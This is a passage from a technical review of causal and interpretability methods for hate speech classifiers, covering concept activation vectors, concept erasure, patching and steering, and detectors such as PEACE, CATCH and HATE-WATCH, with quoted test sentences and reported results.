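The set consisted of 140 abusive HateCheck cases, such as "[IDENTITY] are disgusting," and 140 harmless cases that condemn these statements, such as "You have to stop calling [IDENTITY] disgusting." For the concept activation vectors, the researchers described the same groups with 368 words associated with disgust or anger.

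| Classifier | False sufficiency | Gap between mean probabilities | Direction score | Magnitude score | Magnitude score for random texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw | .40 | .20 | 1.00 | .04 | .05 |
| Civil Comments | .41 | .18 | .67 | .05 | .00 |
| TweetEval | .50 | 0 | 1.00 | .15 | .01 |

All three classifiers flagged most of the harmless cases as well as most of the hateful ones at a wide range of thresholds. Even Jigsaw's false sufficiency was much closer to .50 than to 0. TweetEval did worst, since on average it gave the harmless cases the same probability of abuse as the hateful ones.

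The magnitude score, which needs no labelled test set, also singles out TweetEval. The direction score does not, because it is 1.00 for both TweetEval and Jigsaw. Nejadgholi and colleagues conclude that Jigsaw associates negative emotion with abuse but still uses some context, whereas in TweetEval the emotion may override the context. This is the basis for saying that TweetEval over-relies on emotion.

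They repeated the comparison for four emotions, using unprotected groups such as doctors, teachers and "my neighbours". The harmless sentences describe a group's feelings or situation, such as "were infuriated by the injustice", while the abusive ones condemn the group.

| Emotion | Jigsaw: false sufficiency, magnitude | Civil Comments: false sufficiency, magnitude | TweetEval: false sufficiency, magnitude |
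|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | .08, .08 | .13, .05 | .36, .20 |
| Anger | .28, .05 | .35, .02 | .36, .17 |
| Sadness | .14, .03 | .19, .02 | .35, .11 |
| Fear | .22, .05 | .25, .01 | .35, .13 |

The effects are again largest in magnitude for TweetEval. Within each classifier, disgust has the largest effect, which fits the suspicion that condemnation matters more than negative feeling. The categories are imprecise, though, as the lexicon that supplied the words lists "pathetic" under sadness, even though "They are pathetic" is an insult.

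The evidence against TweetEval is weaker here than it looks. TweetEval reached high accuracy on the disgust sentences, but only at a narrow range of thresholds. It could therefore distinguish most abusive sentences from harmless ones, but it gave the two kinds similar probabilities. That makes it hard to choose a threshold without labelled data, but it doesn't mean the classifier disregards context. Comparing magnitudes also assumes that a step of a given size means much the same in each classifier's internal space, which may not be true.

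Another weakness of false sufficiency is that a classifier scores high whether it flags all the sentences or none of them. For anger, the Civil Comments and TweetEval classifiers have almost the same false sufficiency (.35 and .36), but their magnitudes are .02 and .17. The Civil Comments classifier may have missed the abusive sentences rather than flagged the harmless ones. The two measures agree well for disgust but poorly for anger, and three classifiers provide little evidence that one measure can substitute for the other.

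### Erasing a concept

A direction score shows how a classifier responds when a researcher adds a concept. To test whether the classifier depends on the concept, a researcher can try to remove that concept. Comparing posts with and without the concept isn't enough, because the posts may also differ in other ways that affect the classifier's output.

In *CausaLM*, Feder, Oved and colleagues (2021) train BERT further to remove information about one concept, such as the adjectives in a news article, while keeping information about another that might be confounded with it, such as the politician the article is about. They then train one classifier on the altered BERT and one on the original. The estimated effect of the concept is the average difference between the two classifiers' outputs, summed over the possible labels.

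The estimates were tested against real edits. Deleting the adjectives from reviews changed a sentiment classifier's output by .397 on this scale. The method's estimate was .385, while comparing groups of unedited reviews gave .01. In another test, changing the apparent race of the person in sentences about moods changed a mood classifier's output by .014. The estimate was .046, about three times the real effect but still small.

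The procedure trains a second classifier, so it estimates how predictions would differ if training had started from a model without the concept. A moderator might have a slightly different question, about an existing hate speech classifier. Unlike the second classifier, that classifier can't learn to make up for the missing concept by using other features.

To study an existing classifier, researchers usually remove the concept from its representations directly. An older method, iterative nullspace projection, first trains a probe, a simple linear classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. The method then deletes the direction the probe relied on and repeats the process with new probes until they fail. If the model then does worse at its task, researchers usually conclude that it was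 using the concept.

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, proved that this conclusion can be wrong even in favourable conditions. They imagine a classifier that predicts people's professions without using gender. If gender and profession correlate in the data, a gender probe tends to rely partly on profession because this separates the hardest examples more clearly, even when the gender information alone would allow perfect accuracy. Deleting the probe's direction then damages the information about profession, so the classifier gets worse and a researcher may wrongly conclude that it used gender.

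In Kumar and colleagues' experiments, the damage grew with the correlation between the concept and the task, until the classifier did no better than chance. This method is risky for hate speech detection because hateful posts are often negative, so a sentiment probe trained on them would probably pick up signs of hate as well. When Feder and colleagues used nullspace projection in the mood experiment, they estimated the effect of race at .591, about 40 times the real figure.

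Newer methods do less damage. In *LEACE* (2023), Belrose and colleagues proved that no linear probe can do better than a constant guess if, and only if, the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. For sentiment, negative and positive posts would need the same average. They also derived the smallest change that achieves this:

x′ = x − W⁺PW(x − mean of x)

W rescales the space so that its directions are uncorrelated and have equal variance. P picks out the part that correlates with the concept, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. The result is x with that part removed.

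Erasing a feature with a smaller change to the model's internal state gives a more believable estimate of how much the model relies on it. When Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information from every layer of the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, its prediction error rose from .69 to 1.73 bits per byte. Erasing random directions left the error at .69. An earlier method with the same guarantee raised it to 3.24, so an experiment using only that method would have greatly overstated the model's reliance on parts of speech.

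The guarantee covers only linear information, and later layers of a model may be able to recover the concept in a nonlinear way. Erasing sentiment can also alter information about hate, because the two are correlated. Suppose one number in a classifier's representation is 1 for hateful posts and 0 for others, and 60% of negative posts are hateful, compared with 10% of other posts. This number then averages 0.6 for negative posts and 0.1 for the others. Erasing sentiment must make these averages equal, which changes the number even though it encodes hate rather than sentiment. The hate score could therefore change even if the classifier never used sentiment.

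Controls can catch some of these errors. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, set out a sequence of checks for amnesic probing, which is the practice of erasing a concept and watching the model's performance:

1. A probe should find the concept before the erasure and fail to find it afterwards.
2. The model should do worse at its task after the erasure.
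3. It should lose more than it does when the researcher erases the same number of random directions.
4. Giving the correct values of the concept back to the model should restore most of the loss.

They applied the checks to BERT and grammatical information. In one test, they erased the grammatical relations between words and measured how accurately BERT predicted words. Its accuracy was 94% before any erasure.

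| Method | Accuracy after erasing grammatical relations | Accuracy after erasing random directions |
|---|---|---|
| Nullspace projection | 9% | 5% |
| Mean projection | 79% | 94% |
| LEACE | 87% | 94% |

The result for nullspace projection is not decisive, because the random control did even more harm. Nullspace projection used 779 projections, while the other methods used 41 each. LEACE and mean projection, which deletes the direction between each class's average and the average of the remaining classes, both gave clear results. After the researchers restored the correct grammatical labels, accuracy was about 97% with either method and 87% with nullspace projection.

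Erasure also removes a concept as a whole, while a researcher may want to know what would happen if a negative post were positive. Lemberger and Saillenfest (2024), in *Explaining Text Classifiers with Counterfactual Representations*, change the concept's value instead. They keep the part of the representation that carries no linear information about the concept and use real texts with the desired value to predict the rest. This could separate the effect of making a neutral post negative from that of making it positive.

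### Patching and steering

Two further interventions act on a model while it processes a text. Patching copies internal values computed for one text into the processing of another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the representation, often with a large multiplier. The derivative along a concept activation vector predicts the effect of a very small amount of steering in that direction.

Changing a model's output by pushing its representation along a direction doesn't prove that the model normally uses that direction. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested a feature of Google's Gemma 2 2B that other researchers had linked to questions about unfamiliar people and things. Those researchers had found it with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a representation into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Steering with this feature raised the share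 of questions that Gemma declined to answer from 33% to 79%. But when Che and Li set the feature, at a single point in the text, to a high value that it also reaches on ordinary questions, the share rose by only 1.5 percentage points, which could be chance. Setting it at the same point to the extreme value that steering produces raised the share by 12 points.

A strong push can thus set off computations that ordinary inputs don't. Che and Li therefore use only values that occur naturally, and compare pairs of matched texts. Suppose text A gets a high score, a similar text B gets a low one, and a researcher swaps the feature's values between them:

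installation = (score of B with A's value − score of B) / (score of A − score of B)

removal = (score of A − score of A with B's value) / (score of A − score of B)

Installation measures how much of the difference in scores the feature can produce by itself, and removal measures how much the model depends on the feature. In an invented example, a classifier gives "Immigrants are terrible" a score of .90 and "Immigrants are wonderful" a score of .10. Copying the first sentence's value on a sentiment direction into the second raises the second's score to .70, so installation is .75. Copying the second sentence's value into the first lowers the first's score only to .86, so removal is .05. The direction can produce a high score, but the classifier barely depends on it, perhaps because the word "terrible" also affects the score through other parts of the representation.

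Che and Li also ran a rescue test. They altered an earlier layer so that both the feature and the behaviour changed, then restored the feature to its natural value and measured how much of the behaviour returned.

| Feature | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical number in Pythia, a small language model (147 features together) | .95 | .95 | .88 |
| Direction for unfamiliar things in Llama 3.1 8B | .89 | .07 | .26 |
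| Direction for unfamiliar things in Gemma 2 2B | .27 | .61 | .09 |
| Single sparse-autoencoder feature for unfamiliar things in Gemma 2 2B | .12 | .07 | not tested |

As in the invented case, Llama's direction was almost enough to produce the behaviour, but removing it made little difference. A small effect from removal doesn't prove that a model ignores a feature, because other components can compensate or the same information can be stored in several places. Che and Li saw this with a direction that makes a model refuse instructions. Removing it at one point in the text lowered refusals by 6 points, while removing it from every layer and position lowered them by 45.

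In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) found a similar redundancy in GPT-2 small, an early language model. GPT-2 had to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Munigety found features that were strongly active when a particular name was the answer. Removing one weakened GPT-2's preference for that name and had almost no effect on other names, so the features had a causal role. But GPT-2 still preferred the right name in 98% of sentences after Munigety removed fifteen of them together. The features that distinguished their names most sharply tended to have the smallest effects (r = −.56), although with only ten features that correlation could be due to chance.

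Another of Munigety's results is relevant to distribution shift. When the sentences used a different construction, the features were almost as active as before, but the average effect of removing one fell from .89 to .42. If sentiment behaves the same way, a sentiment feature could still respond to negative posts on a new platform but have less influence on the hate score. Checking only whether the feature is active would not reveal this change.

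Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers who make causal claims about a model's internals should state the assumptions behind them. Researchers who use patching assume that the copied value acts through the model's normal route and doesn't activate a normally inactive one. Those who use sparse autoencoders assume that the features are real units of the model's computation. That is doubtful, since another team found that about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were missing from a smaller one trained on the same model. Those who use erasure assume that the concept sits in the part of the representation they edit, and that the edit removes all of it.

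Lin and Liu checked ten well-known papers and found none with a section on the assumptions needed to justify its causal claims. Eight relied at least partly on a measured effect as causal support without separating it from those assumptions. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. In their 2023 study, Nejadgholi and colleagues do state one important assumption, that a concept corresponds to a straight direction in the representation, and they note that some concepts may not.

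Adding "They are terrible." to a tweet raises the predicted probability of toxicity, which is good evidence that the wording affects the classifier, because the input is real text. The direction scores are evidence that the classifier would respond if its internal representation were shifted along the sentiment direction. Neither measures how much the score for an ordinary hateful post depends on its sentiment. That would require removing sentiment from the model's representations of such posts and measuring how much their scores change.

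### How little of this work concerns hate speech

Few researchers have applied these methods to hate speech or toxicity. Besides the two studies discussed here, Nejadgholi and colleagues published an earlier one in 2022, which used concept activation vectors to measure an abuse classifier's sensitivity to anti-Asian hate related to COVID-19. The erasure experiments described here deal with grammar, gender, race, moods and reviews, and the patching and steering experiments deal with factual questions, refusals, names and grammar. Their lessons about method probably apply to hate speech classifiers too, but their numbers don't measure how those classifiers use sentiment.

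None of these studies tests aggression. Anger is the closest concept, but the anger sentences include some about people who "were infuriated by the injustice", which isn't aggressive, and a calmly worded threat can be aggressive without any angry words. In 2022, Nejadgholi and colleagues named threats of violence as a concept for future work. A test of aggression would need pairs of sentences that are about equally negative and have the same target, such as "I will hurt you" and "I am scared of you", so that the direction for aggression didn't just reproduce the one for sentiment. PEACE, the detector that treats sentiment and aggression as causal cues, therefore has some indirect support from this work for sentiment but none for aggression.

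## Training a detector on sentiment and aggression

Sheth and colleagues built PEACE around sentiment and aggression to see whether the two cues help on platforms the detector has never seen.

### How PEACE works

PEACE contains three copies of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer language model. One labels the sentiment of a text as positive, neutral or negative, and another labels the text as aggressive or not. Both were already fine-tuned for those tasks, and Sheth and colleagues froze them so that training on hate speech doesn't change them. The third copy is the hate speech detector.

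The two frozen models contribute attention weights. In each layer of RoBERTa, every token draws information from the other tokens, and the attention weights set how much it draws from each. PEACE uses them as follows:

1. It takes the attention weights from the last layer of the sentiment model. The layer computes several sets of weights in parallel, and PEACE averages them:

   M = average of softmax(QKᵀ / √d)

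   Q and K are tables of numbers that the layer computes from the tokens, d is their width, and softmax turns each row into positive weights that add up to 1. For a post with k tokens, M has k rows and k columns.
2. It keeps the row of M that belongs to a special token representing the whole post. This row, S, contains one weight for each token. The aggression model supplies a similar row, A.
3. A small network g merges the two rows into one weight per token:

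   C = g(S, A)

4. PEACE multiplies every number in the hate detector's list for a token by that token's weight:

   F = R ⊙ C

R holds the original lists, and F holds the weighted ones. The classification head takes the whole-post token's list in F as input and outputs ŷ, the probability that the post is hateful.

Training adjusts the hate detector, the classification head and g to reduce the cross-entropy loss, −Σ y log ŷ, where y is the annotators' label and ŷ is the predicted probability. Sheth and colleagues included g because aggression may be the stronger cue in one post and sentiment in another.

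Here is "I hate women" with invented weights, assuming that g simply averages the two cues:

| Token | Sentiment model's attention | Aggression model's attention | Merged weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-post token | .20 | .20 | .20 |
| I | .05 | .05 | .05 |
| hate | .60 | .50 | .55 |
| women | .15 | .25 | .20 |

PEACE multiplies the numbers for "hate" by .55 and those for "I" by .05, which gives "hate" more emphasis. The classification head uses only the whole-post token, so the published equations, taken literally, let the cues affect the prediction only through that token's weight, here .20. If the token's list of numbers began with 1.5 and −0.5, the head would receive 0.3 and −0.1. The weight can still depend on every word, because g receives all the attention weights at once, but it can only rescale the post's representation.

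The attention weights also leave out the labels that the cue models would assign. "Immigrants are wonderful" and "Immigrants are terrible" could produce almost the same weights, since the adjective determines the sentiment of both. PEACE gives the hate detector information about which words matter to sentiment, but not about whether the sentiment is negative. The detector has to infer that from the text, as any other fine-tuned classifier does.

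### Scores on five datasets

Sheth and colleagues used five English datasets:

| Dataset | Posts or comments | Hateful |
|---|---|---|
| Gab | 31,640 | 24.2% |
| Reddit | 13,633 | 31% |
| Wikipedia | 113,728 | 20% |
| Twitter, Reddit and YouTube combined | 86,283 | 57.2% |
| FRENK (Facebook comments about LGBT people and migrants) | 10,034 | 35.8% |

They trained each detector on one dataset and tested it on all five, which gives five tests on familiar data and 20 transfers. They compared PEACE with four other detectors:

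- HateBERT, a BERT model trained further on about 1.5 million Reddit messages from communities suspended for promoting hate
- HateXplain, a BERT model trained with the words that annotators had marked as their reasons for a label
- ImpCon, which learns to represent similar posts similarly
- POS+EMO, which uses parts of speech, writing style and a lexicon of emotional words

In the table below, the first number is PEACE's macro-F1 and the second is the highest score among the other four detectors.

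| Trained on | Gab | Reddit | Wikipedia | Combined | FRENK |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | .76 / .84 | .71 / .70 | .78 / .74 | .70 / .71 | .69 / .71 |
| Reddit | .61 / .59 | .88 / .89 | .74 / .66 | .78 / .77 | .54 / .49 |
| Wikipedia | .68 / .65 | .72 / .74 | .97 / .95 | .78 / .74 | .65 / .61 |
| Combined | .63 / .60 | .74 / .74 | .78 / .71 | .95 / .96 | .53 / .48 |
| FRENK | .69 / .67 | .71 / .66 | .81 / .76 | .78 / .65 | .78 / .79 |

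PEACE had the best score in 16 of the 20 transfers, tied in one and lost three. On average, it scored about three points higher than the best rival in each transfer. This comparison understates its practical advantage, because a developer couldn't know in advance which rival would do best on a new platform. When tested on data from the platform it was trained on, PEACE won only on Wikipedia, and on Gab it scored eight points below HateBERT and HateXplain. These results roughly fit the argument for causal features, since a detector that gives up shortcuts should do worse on its training platform and better on others.

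PEACE's method helped detectors trained on FRENK the most and hardly helped those trained on Gab. Many of the differences are only one or two points, and the published results don't show how much scores vary between training runs.

PEACE still performed worse under distribution shift, even with the cues. Its macro-F1 averaged .87 on familiar data and .70 on the transfers, a drop of 17 points. HateBERT dropped 24 points, from .88 to .64, and HateXplain dropped 20, from .85 to .65.

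POS+EMO also uses emotion, but it had the lowest average on the transfers, at .56, so adding information about emotion to a detector is not enough to make it transfer well. Sheth and colleagues attribute the low score to ungrammatical posts, which make parts of speech and emotional words hard to identify.

### New targets and missing cues

The datasets differ in platform, annotators and definition of hate speech, so a test within one dataset is easier to interpret. Sheth and colleagues trained the detectors on FRENK comments about one group, either migrants or LGBT people, and tested them on comments about the other. PEACE scored .78 when trained on the comments about migrants, against .74 for the next-best detector, and .72 when trained on those about LGBT people, against .67. These leads suggest that PEACE depends less than the other detectors on vocabulary specific to one target.

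The main comparison also mixes the effect of the cues with the choice of language model, because PEACE uses RoBERTa, while HateBERT and HateXplain use the older BERT. An ablation, which removes parts of a system to see what they contribute, avoids this problem. Sheth and colleagues trained versions of PEACE on Reddit and Gab with both cues, only sentiment, only aggression, or neither. The version with neither, an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, consistently did worst on other platforms. Dropping the cues lowered the scores by 5% to 13%. Aggression usually helped more than sentiment, although sentiment helped more on some datasets.

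### Subtle offence and calls for violence

PEACE makes more mistakes where both cues are weak. Sheth and colleagues examined the errors that the versions trained on the other four datasets made on FRENK, which distinguishes violent from offensive comments. Error rates were higher for the offensive ones. An example from the violent category, "Quick Bomb it.", is openly aggressive. A comment in the offensive category includes the phrase "they breed like grasshoppers", which compares migrants to insects without a threat or an insulting adjective, so it contains little for either cue model to detect.

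This fits the expectation that the two cues work better for explicit hate than for implicit hate.

PEACE also made more errors on comments about migrants than on those about LGBT people, especially after training on Reddit or the combined dataset. Sheth and colleagues noticed that the hate in those two datasets, like the hate in FRENK's LGBT comments, was mostly aimed at individuals. The comments about migrants more often attacked the whole group. Sentiment and aggression don't distinguish an attack on a person from an attack on a group, so they do little to help a detector trained mostly on one kind recognize the other.

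### Other explanations for the better transfer

The ablation shows that the cue models helped. The gain may have come from their knowledge of sentiment and aggression, or from their extra training on social media text. Sheth and colleagues took both models from earlier work, citing *TweetEval* (Barbieri, Camacho-Collados and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of seven tweet classification tasks. Barbieri and colleagues trained RoBERTa further on 60 million unlabelled tweets before fine-tuning it for each task.

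Such training can improve transfer even without sentiment or aggression cues. In the benchmark's task of detecting hate against immigrants and women, the test tweets come from a different period than the validation tweets and cover different topics. Barbieri and colleagues found that the additional tweets raised RoBERTa's macro-F1 by only 1.3 points on the validation set, from .765 to .778, but by 5.7 points on the test set, from .466 to .523. In PEACE, exposure to more tweets can affect the hate detector only through the attention weights, so its effect may be smaller, but the sentiment and aggression cues also affect the detector only through those weights.

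None of the benchmark's seven tasks is called aggression detection, and the closest are offensive language detection and hate speech detection. If the aggression model came from either of them, PEACE combines two detectors of closely related things, and its better transfer might come from training on a second set of abusive posts. Sheth and colleagues partly attribute the strength of the aggression cue to aggression and hate being very similar tasks, which fits this reading. An offensive language classifier would also be a poor measure of aggression, especially TweetEval's, which did poorly at distinguishing hateful statements from condemnations of them in Nejadgholi and colleagues' tests.

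The ablation doesn't include a control that uses an irrelevant cue. Sheth and colleagues could have fine-tuned a third model on the same tweets with shuffled sentiment labels and fed its attention weights into PEACE. They could also have assigned the real weights to the wrong words. If PEACE transferred equally well with these weights, the improvement would not be due to sentiment or aggression.

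Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, used controls of this kind for a different task. They located directions for eight emotions inside two small Qwen models and removed them while the models classified sentiment. As a matched control, they removed random directions. Removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by 2.39 percentage points more than removing random ones in the smaller model, and by 1.10 points more in the larger one.

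Khan and colleagues also trained classifiers to correct the models' mistakes on 20,000 Amazon reviews. Corrections based on emotion improved accuracy, but they didn't consistently beat corrections based only on the margin between the models' own scores. They conclude that their results don't establish a uniquely emotional mechanism.

### What the attention weights show

Sheth and colleagues also offer a case study as evidence that PEACE uses the right words. In a Gab post attacking liberal feminists, they consider "sheeple" and "get it one day" decisive. Both cue models gave "sheeple" a high weight, and the sentiment model also attended to "get it one day". PEACE's hate detector attended to both expressions, while HateXplain and ImpCon missed "sheeple". In a Reddit post with implied hate, HateXplain and ImpCon focused on "putridity", whereas PEACE's cue models focused on "forced eradication"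 and "unworthy".

A high attention weight is weak evidence that a word affects the prediction. By the last layer, the model's representation of "sheeple" already contains information from the surrounding words, so attention to that position may be attention to its context. Information from earlier layers can also reach the output without passing through the last layer's attention. Replacing "sheeple" with a neutral word and measuring the change in the score would test the word's effect directly, but the case study doesn't do this. It also covers only a few posts, and people judged which words ought to matter after seeing the posts.

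### Training on emotion and hate together

Other researchers have tried to teach detectors about emotion through multi-task learning, in which a model trains on several tasks and shares some of its weights between them. Rajamanickam, Mishra and colleagues (2020), in *Joint Modelling of Emotion and Abusive Language Detection*, alternated between abuse detection and recognising 11 emotions in tweets. Their training objective was:

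(1 − β) × abuse loss + β × emotion loss

They found that β = 0.1 worked best, which gave emotion little weight. They used an older type of network that reads a text word by word, and tested it on a dataset of offensive tweets and on Waseem and Hovy's dataset of racist and sexist tweets. When the two tasks shared one encoder, the part of the network that turns text into numbers, adding emotion raised macro-F1 by 0.1 points on the offensive tweets and lowered it by 0.4 points on Waseem and Hovy's dataset.

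The gains became significant, at 1.6 and 1.2 points, only when Rajamanickam and colleagues added a second encoder for abuse alone and gave it nine tenths of the weight. The detector trained without emotion had only one encoder, so the extra encoder may explain part of the improvement. Testing a version with two encoders and an unrelated second task would show how much came from emotion.

In *Multi-Task Learning with Sentiment, Emotion, and Target Detection to Recognize Hate Speech*, Plaza-del-Arco, Halat and colleagues (2021) trained BERT to separate hateful, offensive or profane posts from all others, along with up to three additional tasks. The data for the main task came from the 2019 and 2021 editions of a competition.

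| Additional tasks | Macro-F1, 2019 test | Macro-F1, 2021 test |
|---|---|---|
| None | .777 | .790 |
| Sentiment | .780 | .792 |
| Emotion | .787 | .771 |
| Target | .788 | .785 |
| All three | .799 | .795 |

Emotion and target helped in 2019 but hurt in 2021. Combining all three tasks helped in both years, but the advantage shrank from 2.2 points to 0.5, and the 2021 test had only 1,281 tweets. Recall for the hateful and offensive class rose by about six points in 2019 and three in 2021, so the combined model found more of the posts that moderators would look for.

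The 2019 gain is probably overstated, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues tried six emotion datasets on the 2019 test set and kept the one with the highest score, .787. The other five gave scores between .771 and .779, about the same as BERT without emotion training. The best dataset also includes "hate" among its emotions, which the researchers suggest is one reason it worked. The model may have benefited from more examples of hatred rather than from a general understanding of emotion.

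### Emotion lexicons and stronger language models

*Emotionally Informed Hate Speech Detection* (Chiril, Pamungkas and colleagues, 2021) added emotion to the input of the final layers. The researchers looked up each tweet's words and phrases in two lexicons and encoded the associated emotions in six ways. They list one encoding for each detector and test, presumably the best. Across nine overlapping tests on racism, xenophobia, sexism and misogyny, adding emotion improved three older kinds of network in 18 of 27 comparisons. It improved a multi-task BERT in only three of nine, by less than one point each time, and lowered its score on xenophobia by 4.5 points.

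A lexicon of about 1,000 hateful and insulting words helped the same BERT model in six of nine tests, by as much as 5.7 points. Information about hateful vocabulary apparently helped BERT more than information about emotion, perhaps because the model had already learned to recognise emotion from ordinary text.

Chiril and colleagues also tested detectors on topics missing from their training data, which is closer to what PEACE was built for. Emotion features improved F1 in 12 of 16 comparisons, but ten of those gains were 1.1 points or less. The largest gain was six points, on xenophobia. None of the comparisons used BERT.

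*Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) tests emotion features for detecting implicit hate with BERTweet, a version of BERT for tweets. Adding the probabilities of six emotions and an "other" category raised macro-F1 from .771 to .773, averaged over five training runs. Scores varied by about .006 between runs, so the gain is negligible. Adding both emotion and background information written by a language model lowered the score slightly, to .768.

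The same experiments produced much better transfer without an emotion cue. NV-Embed, a 7-billion-parameter model that turns text into lists of numbers, took only the tweet as input. After fine-tuning on the implicit hate dataset, it scored .848 on ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minorities, compared with .645 for the best earlier method in the comparison. The larger models tested generally transferred better.

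Better training data can help too. *PersonaHate* (2026) describes generating hate speech examples by having a language model write as different personas. Detectors trained on these examples performed fairly consistently on four datasets with different sources and labelling schemes, again without a separate cue for sentiment or aggression. Larger models and more varied examples may lead a detector to use causal features, but improved transfer alone can't show that they do.

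## Training a detector to separate hate from target, platform and style

PEACE works only if someone has picked the right cues in advance. Three later detectors, CATCH, HATE-WATCH and CADET, learn which cues to use during training. Each turns a post into two or more lists of numbers, called codes, and predicts the label from only one. That code is meant to hold whatever makes the post hateful, while the others hold properties such as the target and the style.

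### Variational autoencoders

All three detectors use a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress its input. An encoder turns the input into a code, and a decoder rebuilds the input from that code. The encoder outputs a mean μ and a spread σ for each number, and the code is a random draw:

code = μ + σ × noise

Training minimises a sum:

loss = reconstruction error + weight × divergence

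The divergence measures how far the encoder's output differs from a fixed reference distribution, usually independent bell curves with mean 0 and variance 1. A code that matched the reference exactly for every post would carry no information about the posts, so the divergence acts as a penalty on information. Researchers call a set of codes disentangled if each captures a different property of the input. Changing the target of a post would then change only the target code.

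### CATCH

Sheth and colleagues gave CATCH two codes, following their graph, in which the target has no influence on the label:

1. RoBERTa-base turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. One small network turns that list into a continuous "causal" code.
3. Another turns it into a discrete target code for eight categories, such as race, religion and disability. Training can't adjust a hard choice between categories smoothly, so CATCH uses a soft approximation, which puts most of the weight on one category.
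4. A decoder from the language model BART rebuilds the post from both codes.
5. A final layer predicts the hate label from the causal code alone.

The training loss, with the published weights, is:

hate error + 0.5 × [reconstruction error + 0.05 × target terms + 0.05 × causal divergence]

The target terms include the error in predicting the annotated target, multiplied by a further 0.001. The target labels therefore have a weight of 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.000025, against 1 for the hate labels. Nothing in the loss directly prevents the causal code from also storing the target. The divergence discourages this because it grows when the same information is stored twice, but its effect is also weak.

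Sheth and colleagues trained each detector on one platform and tested it on all four. They compared CATCH with PEACE, HateBERT, HateXplain, the emotion-based POS+EMO, and EasyMix, which creates extra training examples by combining existing ones. In the table, the first number is CATCH's macro-F1 and the second is the best score among the other detectors.

| Trained on | Gab | Reddit | Twitter | YouTube |
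|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gab | .82 / .89 | .72 / .69 | .69 / .65 | .66 / .64 |
| Reddit | .58 / .56 | .86 / .98 | .60 / .55 | .76 / .70 |
| Twitter | .67 / .65 | .69 / .66 | .78 / .86 | .68 / .65 |
| YouTube | .56 / .62 | .72 / .69 | .64 / .59 | .79 / .88 |

CATCH did best in 11 of the 12 transfers, averaging .66, against .62 for PEACE and .61 for HateBERT. On its training platform, it scored 7 to 12 points below the best rival. PEACE showed a similar pattern in its own tests, and both results fit the argument for causal features.

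CATCH's lead over PEACE is the more informative, because both detectors use RoBERTa. But Sheth and colleagues didn't compare CATCH with an ordinary fine-tuned RoBERTa, so the scores don't show how much the two codes add. Removing parts of CATCH lowered its scores by 10% to 18%, but every version they describe still had both codes. The YouTube dataset has only 1,026 comments, so a difference of a few points there may depend on a small number of comments.

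GPT-4, given a few examples from each platform, averaged .65 across the four, about the same as CATCH. It did better on Gab and Twitter and worse on Reddit and YouTube.

To check whether the causal code is the same across platforms, Sheth and colleagues drew two-dimensional maps of the codes for posts from different platforms. CATCH's codes overlapped more than the representations inside PEACE, HateBERT and HateXplain. An invariant code should produce this overlap, but so would a code that had lost information.

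### HATE-WATCH

CATCH needs to know the target of each training post, and many datasets don't record it. Sheth, Kumarage and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Platform Hate Speech Detection with Weakly Supervised Causal Disentanglement*, introduced HATE-WATCH, which keeps CATCH's design but learns the target code without target labels. A small classifier guesses a category for each post from its target code, and training treats the confident guesses as if they were labels. Confidence is:

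w = 1 − H / log C

H is the entropy of the guess, which measures how evenly it spreads its probability over the C categories. A guess that puts all its probability on one category has w = 1, and one that spreads it evenly has w = 0. HATE-WATCH keeps posts with w of at least .95 and compares them in pairs. If two posts have the same guessed category, the loss is d², where d is the distance between their target codes, so training pulls the codes together. If the categories differ, the loss is max(0, 2 − d)², which pushes the codes apart until d reaches 2. Another term penalises overconfident guesses.

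The published method uses no outside information about targets. The model makes the guesses itself, and the loss rewards tidy, well-separated groups regardless of what they represent. The groups could be targets, but they could equally be topics or kinds of conversation.

Sheth and colleagues tested HATE-WATCH on the same Gab and YouTube data as CATCH and on two datasets without target labels. These were a Reddit dataset and the 2017 Davidson tweets, with offensive tweets counted as hateful. They report an average macro-F1 of .66 for HATE-WATCH and .65 for PEACE, but those averages include tests on each detector's own training platform. In the 12 tests on a platform the detector wasn't trained on, HATE-WATCH averaged .60, PEACE .58 and HateBERT .55, and HATE-WATCH beat PEACE in ten.

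CATCH averages .18 in the same comparison because the 12 tests it couldn't run without target labels count as zeros. On the four it did run, it averaged .71, against .69 for HATE-WATCH. The comparison also raises doubt about the only transfer CATCH lost, from YouTube to Gab. HateBERT's score on that transfer is .62 in the CATCH paper but .52 in this one, although the other scores the two papers share for Gab and YouTube are identical. If .52 is right, CATCH won all 12 transfers.

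Sheth and colleagues also varied where the information about targets came from:

| Source of target information | Gab to YouTube | YouTube to Gab |
|---|---|---|
| Annotators (CATCH) | .66 | .56 |
| The model's own confident guesses (HATE-WATCH) | .65 | .53 |
| GPT-4 | .60 | .51 |
| None | .59 | .43 |

GPT-4 named the wrong target for 15% to 20% of posts, and Sheth and colleagues attribute the lower scores obtained with its labels to this noise. It is odd, though, that labels right at least 80% of the time should help less than the guesses of a model that never saw a target label. Perhaps HATE-WATCH benefits from sorting posts into any consistent groups, even if they have little connection to targets. The Gab and YouTube datasets both have target labels, so a researcher could check how often HATE-WATCH's groups match them.

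### CADET

Differences in target are only part of the problem. A detector that learned from slurs and threats may miss irony and stereotype, even when the target is the same. CADET, by Zhao and colleagues, adds codes for style and context:

1. RoBERTa turns the post into a list of numbers, and small networks derive four codes from it. Motive and context are continuous, target is a choice among groups, and style is either explicit or implicit.
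2. Further networks merge the context code into each of the other three.
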